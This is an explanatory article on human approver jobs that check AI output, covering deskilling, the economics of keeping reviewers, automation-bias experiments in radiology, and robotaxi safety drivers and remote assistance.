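# Human approver jobs as a stage in automation: do they preserve expertise or erode it?

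## What is a human approver, and what does the job consist of?

A human approver is a person whose main task is to accept, correct or reject a machine's work. Such jobs tend to appear when software can do most of a task but still makes enough mistakes that nobody wants to release its output unchecked. Many translators now correct machine drafts, and many programmers review machine-written code. Researchers disagree about how this work affects the approver's own ability. Reading the machine's output every day might maintain an expert's skill, or it might take away the practice that built it.

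One example comes from Norway, where newspapers began opening their articles with summaries written by AI sooner than most. VG, the biggest of these papers, ran one in September 2023 saying that someone had shot the footballer Erling Haaland. He had actually posed as a Viking for a photographer, and the model had misread a word. Newsrooms kept the summaries but added human review, according to Trattner (2026), in *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*. At the papers Trattner works with, an editor now reads every summary before publication.

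For each article that comes in during a shift, the software writes a summary of a few lines to go at the top. The editor compares the summary with the article, then approves, corrects or rejects it. The editor writes only when a summary is wrong.

*AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on why checking differs from writing. People generally know when they have finished making something, but a checker does not know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like, and so has no obvious point at which to stop looking. The problem is easier for the summary editor, who can compare a short text with its source, than for someone reviewing a thousand lines of generated code with no source to compare them with.

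### The approver's neighbours

People often call all such work "human in the loop", but that phrase is broader than the approver role and covers any arrangement in which a person must act before an automated output takes effect. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, includes the case where OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator stopped so that the user could enter a password or payment details. Typing a password doesn't require the user to judge the agent's work.

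An exception handler gets only the cases that the machine passes on. IKEA introduced a customer-service bot in 2021, and by the summer of 2026 it was handling nearly three-quarters of the customers who used it. The company retrained the 8,500 people in its call centres to take the hard cases and to sell interior design over video. Trattner says of these workers that "they are the check", which seems too generous, because they don't hear about a false answer from the bot if the customer leaves satisfied. An approver would have seen that answer before the customer did.

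An auditor samples the work after its release, and so can estimate how often the machine goes wrong but cannot stop any particular mistake. A manager decides what the work is for, including how long a summary should be and whether to run summaries at all. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) draw a related line between setting goals and verifying output in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of research on people working with AI. They see no obvious reason why handing work to a machine should erode the ability to set goals, but argue that verification is a skill that may erode without practice. One person can do several of these jobs in an afternoon, but the risks differ, and it is the approver who needs to be able to spot bad work unprompted.

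### A sequence that may or may not hold

Many accounts of automation describe the approver's job as a middle stage. At first a person produces the work alone, then with some help from software. Next the software produces the work and the person approves every item. Later the person approves only a sample, or only the exceptions, and eventually nobody reviews anything.

Rajpal's position paper about freelancers, *From Producing to Validating* (2026), describes clients who first use AI for routine work, then find defects in the output and hire freelancers to fix them at lower rates than they once paid for original work. Rajpal thinks this arrangement is a trap for freelancers, because as models improve there will be less to fix, and the fixing will be automated next. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that experts who verify machine output also produce data that can train a machine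 to replace them. For example, when an editor corrects a summary, the original and corrected versions can be used as training data. The same paper predicts that the last roles to be automated will be those where it takes a long time to find out whether a decision was right.

All of this is a hypothesis, and the last step, the disappearance of the fixing work, is a forecast that rests more on argument than on observation. Rajpal draws on published studies and ongoing interviews with freelancers. A job can also stop at any stage or return to an earlier one. The Norwegian newsrooms seem to have gone backwards, since by Trattner's account they put a person between the model and publication after something had gone wrong.

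A whole job doesn't have to move at once, either. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms organise work around AI, illustrates this with a production process of seven steps, of which three are manual, two are done with AI assistance and two are automatic. The firm groups the steps into five tasks and the tasks into three jobs, and one worker may do both manual and AI-based work. Over longer periods the firm can change these groupings. Approving can therefore move from one job title to another, which matters when counting approvers. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) points out that a dedicated job can stop being viable even while some of its human tasks remain. An employer may find it simpler to call in a specialist occasionally for review or escalation.

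### Jobs as bundles of tasks

These accounts rest on what labour economists call the task view of jobs. A job is a bundle of tasks, and when automation removes some of them, the value of the others changes. The tasks are bundled for practical reasons. Most professionals file their own travel expenses, for instance, because only the traveller knows why each expense arose.

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, use the task view to explain why automation has affected similar-looking jobs so differently. They compare two clerical occupations that computers transformed. Accounting clerks lost mostly simpler work, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving that takes training. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their work and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. Their model therefore predicts that accounting clerks will become scarcer and better paid, since fewer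 people can do the remaining work, while inventory clerks will become more numerous and worse paid.

| | Employed in 1980 | Employed in 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 US occupations. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

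If approving takes less skill than producing, the approver resembles the inventory clerk, and more people will qualify for the job at lower pay. If it takes as much skill or more, the approver resembles the accounting clerk. Rajpal describes freelancers whose clients pay them as if almost anyone could validate text, though catching text that is fluent but wrong takes skill and time. Automation may also help some workers in an occupation and hurt others. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) presents a model in which workers have different mixes of skills and automation changes how much each task matters in a job. An editor who drafts slowly but reads closely could benefit.

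In their model, Autor and Thompson assume that once a machine takes over a task, nobody in the economy needs the expertise that went with it. That is reasonable for adding up columns in a ledger, but it fits approver jobs poorly. A person approving a machine's draft translation, for example, presumably has to know how to translate. If so, the job still requires the skill, but the worker is no longer paid to practise it.

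### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Deskilling is the loss of a worker's skill through lack of practice. Airline pilots are the usual example. Trattner notes that in 2013 US regulators asked airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, because relying on automated systems had weakened their handling of the aircraft.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine does the work through which people used to learn it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns of this for junior staff, whose routine tasks have traditionally doubled as their training. For example, a trainee who joins a newsroom where software writes every summary has no skill to lose through disuse, and may review summaries for years without ever having to decide what the story was without a draft to start from.

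Detecting either problem requires measuring unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task, or finds errors in it, without the automated system. It can move in the opposite direction from performance with the system. Trattner recounts an experiment in which Turkish secondary-school students practised mathematics with an AI tutor that either gave answers or offered only hints. Both versions looked successful during practice, and results rose sharply with the one that gave answers. But in the exam, which students sat unaided, those who had used that version scored below classmates who had practised without it. Students who had received only hints suffered no such loss.

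### Two expectations

Optimists about approver jobs expect reviewing to keep experts in contact with the work, since they see many examples, including bad ones, and have to say what is wrong with them. Trattner agrees for as long as the tools are imperfect, and gives an example from writing grant applications. Before AI, a proposal went through three to five versions. One written with an AI assistant in 2026 went through more than a hundred, and most of the time was spent verifying, which involved a lot of contact with the text. Research on earlier tools also offers some encouragement. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They add that generative AI may have a different effect, since a calculator still leaves its user to compose an argument.

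The opposite expectation is that reviewing removes the practice that expertise depends on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge first stated this view in full in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. Bainbridge describes designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operators are left with the remaining tasks, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

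Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Yet taking over calls for more skill than normal running does, because a plant that needs a human to take over is probably in an unusual state.

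Knowledge suffers too, because people retrieve what they use often and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Four decades later, the term "never-skilling" came into use for this problem in AI.

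Watching is also hard because, as laboratory studies have found, even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The operator must also judge whether the automatic controller is doing the job properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge calls this task impossible when the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster.

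Only some of this applies to a newspaper office. Bainbridge's operators had to act within seconds or minutes, whereas an editor can put a summary aside and reread the article. Bainbridge concludes that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her argument about disuse applies more easily, because it depends only on how seldom the person does the work.

Bainbridge also notes that where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it in their normal work. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training. So the two expectations may both be true of the same job at different times. An editor who checks the output of poor summarising software gets daily practice in repairing summaries. If the software improves until a month passes without an error, the practice stops,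 and the editor also becomes more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice and to miss what it fails to flag.

### How much checking people do

Checking AI output has become common, though few people yet do it as their whole job. The most detailed estimate of the hours comes from *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who did most of their work on a computer. Surveyed between December 2025 and January 2026, they reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week on making AI usable. Only 2.2 of those hours went on supervising outputs, though the full 6.4 is widely cited as a measure of checking. Another 2.3 hours went on giving the software context, 1.7 on debugging, and the small remainder on tasks such as cleaning up and switching between tools.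 The answers are self-reported, the sample leans towards heavy users of AI, and the institute behind the survey belongs to Glean, which sells workplace AI.

Some of the checking falls on colleagues. For *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026), Founder Reports surveyed 2,078 US workers recruited in April through the online panel Prolific. It found that 45 percent of workers, and 57 percent of managers and senior leaders, had fixed or redone a coworker's work that relied too heavily on AI. People who join online panels are probably more comfortable with software than the average worker, so these numbers are best read as upper estimates.

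Surveys with broader samples give a rough upper limit on how many workers could be checking AI output full time. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) drew on a survey of 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55 percent of workers do not use AI regularly. These workers may still have to check a colleague's AI output, but they are unlikely to do so all day.

The best evidence on what people do with AI output comes from Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, and the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,106 employed US adults about ten common work tasks. Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling addresses, which avoids much of the self-selection of an online panel. The task that workers most often handed over entirely or almost entirely was designing computer systems or software, at only 10 percent.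 The share for every other task was below 7 percent. Most AI use in mid-2026 was therefore still at the stage where a person produces the work with AI's help.

Respondents said they used 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5 percent. Epoch AI warns against treating the amount of editing as a measure of quality, and someone who makes only light edits may still have read the output carefully. But if skill depends on doing the work by hand, as Bainbridge thought, reworking so few outputs gives people little practice.

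## Why do employers create approver jobs, and when do they end them?

When software drafts summaries or invoices, an employer has to decide whether to pay someone to check each draft before a customer sees it. Releasing drafts unchecked avoids the cost of review, but errors then lead to refunds, corrections or lawsuits. A reviewer costs money on every item, misses some errors and sends back some drafts that were fine. Paying a reviewer is worthwhile if the errors they catch would cost more than their pay and the drafts they wrongly send back.

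### The break-even point

Call the machine's error rate *e*, and the loss from each error that gets out *L*. The reviewer's hit rate, *h*, is the share of real errors that the reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and each wrong rejection costs *C* in delay and needless rework. If reviewing an item costs *w*, mostly in wages, then review pays when:

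*e·h·L* − (1 − *e*)·*f·C* > *w*

The left-hand side is the average loss the reviewer prevents per item, minus the average cost of the reviewer's mistakes. The table below shows three cases with made-up numbers. In each, an error costs $200, a wrong rejection costs $50, the false-alarm rate is 2 percent and a review costs $3.

| Machine's error rate | Reviewer's hit rate | Loss prevented per item | Cost of wrong rejections per item | Gain before paying the reviewer | Decision |
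|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | $6.00 | $0.95 | $5.05 | Keep |
| 1% | 60% | $1.20 | $0.99 | $0.21 | Drop |
| 5% | 30% | $3.00 | $0.95 | $2.05 | Drop |

The first case also shows why employers create the job. Without review, errors cost this employer an average of $10 an item. With review, the employer pays $7.95, made up of $4 for the errors that slip through, 95 cents for wrong rejections and $3 for the reviewer. Having a person write the item from scratch would be cheaper only if that person's pay and mistakes together cost less than $7.95, and few professionals can write anything for that amount.

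In the second case, the software has improved, which is how people usually expect approver jobs to end. If reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, review costs more than it saves once the software's error rate falls below about 3.3 percent.

In the third case, the software makes errors at the same rate as before, but the reviewer catches half as many, perhaps because years of approving have weakened their skill. If the software's error rate is 5 percent, the reviewer has to catch more than about 40 percent of the errors for the job to be worth its cost, so skill loss alone can end the job. The employer might then conclude that people have nothing to add, when the job had made them worse at catching errors.

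The formula treats these quantities as independent, and they probably aren't. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are expensive, points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. As software improves, reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Suppose the error rate falls to 1 percent and the hit rate drops to 30 percent as a result. The reviewer then prevents 60 cents of loss per item but causes 99 cents, so the employer would lose money even if the reviewer worked for free.

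As AI becomes more reliable, the pay needed to keep a supervisor vigilant may also rise until it is prohibitive, and a firm may do better with a less reliable system. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes this theoretical result by Bastani and Cachon, who call it the "human-AI contracting paradox".

An employer can keep review for some items and drop it for others. Suppose 1 percent of all items contain errors, and the software can flag the 10 percent of items most likely to contain them. If 7 percent of the flagged items contain errors, only about a third of a percent of the others do. Reviewing a flagged item then gains $7.47 before wages, while reviewing any other item loses money. The sensible policy is to review only the flagged items, which turns the approver into an exception handler.

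That policy doesn't necessarily mean fewer reviewers, because people tend to produce more items when they are easier to produce. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half. Approval work was growing at Google in 2026. Singh and colleagues report that AI generated about three-quarters of the company's new code, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers then approved it.

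The formula also covers only the present. It omits the value of having someone who can do the work when the system fails, which is the main reason Singh and colleagues consider for keeping workers involved in tasks that AI does better.

### When people make good output worse

Approvers edit drafts as well as accepting or rejecting them, and an edit can spoil a good draft. The clearest evidence that this might matter comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), an experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Merali randomly assigned them to work unassisted or with one of 13 language models of different sizes and ages. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7, and participants who scored at least 5 doubled their pay.

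Merali compared quality only on self-contained tasks, such as analysing data or writing a report, which the models also did alone. People without AI averaged 3.52. The models' own scores rose steadily with the computing power used to train them, and the best exceeded 6.0. People working with a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had.

People raised the scores of weak models from between 3.3 and 3.7 to about 4.3, but lowered those of strong models from between 5 and 6 to about the same score. Merali concludes that people can improve output only if it is at most slightly better than their own, and that they bring much better output down towards their own level.

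For an employer with a good model, that would be a strong argument against paying a reviewer. But Merali's participants were users of AI rather than appointed approvers. They were given a chatbot and a task, not a finished draft to judge fit or unfit to send. Some of them may never have asked the model for a complete answer, in which case they had no 6 to make worse. The tasks took under an hour, and most participants came from an online panel. Average grades are also a poor measure of how well someone catches rare, expensive errors, which is an approver's main job. A reviewer who makes every report slightly clumsier but stops one disastrous report a year could still be worth the money.

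Older experiments on decisions produced similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an approver does. The paper measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two groups in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

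On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When the person was better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding the person made results worse, by 0.54.

One set of experiments in the collection shows both outcomes with the same design and AI of the same accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying images of birds, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone reached 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, the approver's value may fall quickly once the AI becomes better at the task, because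 an approver who is worse at the task is also likely to be worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

These experiments mostly predate generative AI, but *AutoAnalysis*, an update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds much the same thing. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, since few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human checks of that work were small. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though that is a correlation. It suggests that a reviewer might do more good by checking the one part of a contract that the software handles badly than by rereading the whole contract.

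*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a gain rather than a loss. People working with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone. They also improved on their own unaided scores, even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. As in Merali's experiment, the gap between a weak model and a stronger one shrank when people worked with them. The models were old by the time the paper appeared, and the result may not hold for newer models that leave people less to add.

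### Why an employer may misjudge the moment

All this suggests that an ordinary reviewer stops helping at around the point where the machine becomes better than the reviewer. That point is hard to find. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, the management scientists Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gürkan explain why, using a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine through a long series of high-stakes decisions.

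Their example is a doctor who gets a machine's advice on whether to perform a biopsy. If the doctor performs it, the laboratory result shows whether the machine was right. If not, there is no result, and in the model the doctor learns nothing about the machine from that patient. So when the doctor overrules the machine's recommendation to do a biopsy, there is no evidence to show which of them was right. De Véricourt and Gürkan call this verification bias.

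The doctor cares mainly about the patient at hand and won't order an unnecessary biopsy just to test the machine. Under some conditions, the model predicts, the doctor never decides whether to trust the machine, and regularly overrules it without ever ignoring it completely. The doctor may also wrongly conclude that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin (2023), where both researchers work, points out that even a doctor without "algorithm aversion", an inherent mistrust of machines, could therefore overrule the machine often.

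An employer can't easily tell how accurate an approver is. Customers may complain about a faulty invoice that the approver let through, but they never see a correct invoice that the approver rejected, so that rejection looks like a success. An employer who counts rejections will probably overrate the approver, and one who counts complaints may underrate the approver, since complaints reflect only the misses. Neither count gives the hit rate or the false-alarm rate, which can be measured only if someone independently checks which invoices were wrong, at least for a sample.

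Reviewers who find out how their decisions turned out may get better at deciding when to intervene. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 had told participants the correct answer after each case. In those studies, the combination of person and AI tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.12, while in the others it tended to fall short, by 0.17. The difference is uncertain, and no study had varied feedback within a single experiment. Still, it is a reason not to generalize the meta-analysis to all reviewers, because most of its participants, like many real approvers, never had a chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

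### Reasons that outlast accuracy

Some approver jobs survive after the machine becomes more accurate than the person. Liability is one reason, because it can increase the loss from each error. In the example with a 1 percent error rate, review is worth its cost again once an error costs more than about $665, a small loss for a mistake in a contract or a medical record.

Other benefits don't depend on catching errors. Customers may trust a newspaper or a bank more if a person has approved what it sends them, and a named reviewer gives a company someone to point to when things go wrong. Some laws also require a human reviewer whatever the calculation gives. Suppose that having a person's name on an item is worth *B* to the employer. The condition becomes:

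*e·h·L* − (1 − *e*)·*f·C* + *B* > *w*

With a 1 percent error rate and a 60 percent hit rate, the employer keeps the job if *B* is more than $2.79. If *B* is more than $3, the employer gains even from a reviewer who approves everything without reading it, at least until a court or a customer finds out. An employer who needs a signature may therefore keep reviewers who have lost their skill, though it would end the job if it existed only to catch errors.

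The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position this can put people in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even when that person had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it.

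When an automated system causes harm, the blame can fall on the person overseeing it. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone and was not blameless, but federal investigators also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing little about the inattention that comes from watching a system that usually works.

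The writer Cory Doctorow makes a related complaint about office work. In chess, a "centaur" is a person who uses a computer to play better. *Your Boss Loves AI* (Torres, 2026) explains that Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for a person whose job is to catch the mistakes of an AI that does the work. Doctorow argues that reviewers end up responsible for errors they couldn't prevent, because they can't fully verify the output without more or less redoing it. If they did redo it, the employer would save nothing.

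Doctorow's dilemma is too strong as a general claim. Checking a short summary against its source takes less time than writing one, and in the first row of the table, a reviewer who misses 40 percent of errors is still well worth paying. His complaint fits better when an employer sets too fast a pace for careful checking, then blames the reviewer for the errors that get through.

The usual reply to both critics is that someone must answer for decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that if a firm uses another AI to check AI output, someone has to verify that check too, and the chain can end only with a human reviewer because accountability rests with a person. But this doesn't show that the accountable person has to review every item or be the most junior person involved. The manager who chose the system and decided how much checking to pay for could answer for its errors, and has more control than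 the approver over how many there are. Holding an approver responsible seems fair only if that person has the time to check, the skill to recognise an error and the authority to stop it.

### Robotaxi safety drivers

Robotaxi companies created an approver job that they intended to abolish. A safety driver sits behind the wheel while the software drives, accepts its decisions by doing nothing, and takes over when one looks dangerous. The company pays the driver's wages on top of the cost of the sensors and computers, so the arrangement makes little sense as a permanent business. During testing, the wages buy protection against crashes and a record of when the software needed help.

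Alphabet's Waymo began testing in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat in 2017 and opened driverless rides to the public there in 2020. Several competitors reached that stage only in 2026. By August, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin appeared to be running without supervisors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 24 November, Uber and Lucid began driverless tests in the San Francisco area, using software from Nuro (Moon, 2026, *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*). Motional, which is majority-owned by Hyundai, started driverless rides for Uber customers in Las Vegas on 2 December. The same cars had joined the Uber app in March with a person at the wheel, so that person's job lasted about nine months in this service (Modern Robotics, 2026, *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas*).

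According to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026), Nuro tested the cars extensively before removing the safety operator. From December 2025, it ran them around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston with an operator in the driver's seat. It also used large-scale simulation and ran the cars without a driver on a closed course in Las Vegas, where it staged encounters with pedestrians and with vehicles that ignored the right of way. California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Nuro a driverless testing permit in May 2026, about six months before the company used it on public roads.

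This kind of evidence is necessarily indirect, because miles driven with a safety driver measure how safe the car and the person are together. To learn how safe the car would be alone, the company has to work out what would have happened each time the person took over if they had not. Serious crashes are also so rare that a small fleet may not have any in a year, with or without a driver.

Companies can get direct evidence of how safely a car drives without a safety driver only after they remove the driver. Singh and colleagues cite 2024 research that found Waymo's driverless cars crashed at lower rates than human drivers. In hindsight, that supports Waymo's decision to remove its drivers, but it doesn't establish that Nuro's or Tesla's software is equally ready.

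A machine that performs well on average can still fail in unfamiliar situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities meeting situations that they have no script to handle. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several cars entered a construction closure, and the company then suspended freeway driving across the country (Digital Journal, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). An employer whose machine makes expensive mistakes can likewise give it less work to do instead of paying someone to review its work.

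Remote workers took over part of what safety drivers did. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo says it has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The cars were giving over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, which is roughly 34 rides for each hour an agent spent on duty, whereas a safety driver has to sit through every ride.

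Waymo's agents also do different work. They handle exceptions, and don't watch the cars continuously or drive them. When the software can't interpret a situation, it sends a request to an agent, who replies with advice. The software can use or reject that advice, which partly reverses the approver's role. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A specially trained group in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

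Waymo's arrangement isn't universal. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published *Remote Back Seat Operators*, based on answers from seven companies. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. But the report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

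All seven also refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, so outsiders can count the people who replaced Waymo's safety drivers but can't tell how much of the driving still depends on them.

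## How well do people catch errors when their job is to approve?

Whether an approver is worth paying depends largely on the share of errors they catch. This section covers how well approvers catch errors on an ordinary working day, not how much skill they will have left after years of approving. In experiments, people have caught most errors when errors were common and easy to check, and far fewer when errors were rare, well hidden or tedious to look for.

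### Measuring a reviewer

The hit rate alone is a poor measure, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, warns that a test which scores only hits rewards suspicion. Its remedy is to place true but surprising statements beside the errors and count how often people change those too. Psychologists combine the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in a measure called sensitivity, or *d′*:

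*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 percent into 0 and 5 percent into −1.645, so a reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the correct items has a sensitivity of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. Someone who rejects items at random rejects errors and correct items at the same rate, which gives a sensitivity of zero.

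If the employer asks this reviewer to be stricter, the reviewer might catch 95 percent of errors but also reject half of the correct items. Sensitivity would be 1.645 − 0 = 1.645, the same as before. The reviewer is no better at telling good work from bad and has only changed the criterion, which is how much doubt it takes to reject an item.

Small tests need a correction because a reviewer who catches all four errors has a hit rate of 100 percent, for which *z* is infinite. Researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which gives 4.5 out of 5, or 90 percent. Some papers count acceptances instead of rejections. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice, but the sensitivity is the same.

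When errors are rare, even a fairly good reviewer is wrong about most rejections. If 10 of 1,000 items contain errors, a reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the correct items will catch 5 errors and reject about 50 correct items, so roughly ten of every eleven rejections are wrong. A reviewer who keeps hearing about these mistakes will probably start to reject fewer items.

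### Following the machine

Researchers divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the machine did not flag). In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found both kinds among experts as well as novices. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone does not prevent this.

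Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw each image alongside a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

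| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Approximate *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, counts a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion as a hit, and an incorrect rating despite a right suggestion as a false alarm. It somewhat understates how well the readers did, because a reader who spotted a wrong suggestion could still choose another wrong category. Still, the inexperienced readers corrected wrong suggestions about as often as they departed from right ones, so as approvers they would have added almost nothing.

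These figures are not estimates of what happens in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the readers were not treating real patients and that the supposed AI was wrong far more often than the systems in clinical use. Diagnostic Imaging adds that the experiment had no comparison with unaided reading, so some of the 12 mammograms may simply have been hard.

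*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment, in which nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable when working alone, but only 23 percent when they could see the mark. The very experienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. This experiment and the mammography results suggest that expertise protects people from bad advice, but they don't show how completely.

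Errors of omission may be harder to avoid. In July 2026, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues published an eye-tracking experiment with ten mammography readers, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers read 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool had failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent. Where the tool had marked a healthy breast as suspicious, they correctly cleared 39 percent of cases with it, up from 21 percent without it.

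Readers can inspect a marked spot and decide it is harmless, but they have no mark to check when the tool misses a cancer. In those cases, their eyes moved almost as they had without the tool, with 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. They may have looked at some of these cancers and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test set contained unusually many AI mistakes and the unaided reading always came first.

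People don't always follow machines blindly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. In both groups, people rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. However, the participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an approver usually sees the machine's answer first. The problem may also not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

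### Long shifts and rare errors

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge mentioned comes from research by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who investigated in the 1940s why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. His volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second, and the rate rose only slightly after that.

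The pointer's jumps in Mackworth's test were over in a moment, but most approvers check material that stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance tasks like Mackworth's from screening, in which the image stays on the display until the reader moves on. Mackworth's result therefore applies more directly to a robotaxi's safety driver than to an editor reading summaries.

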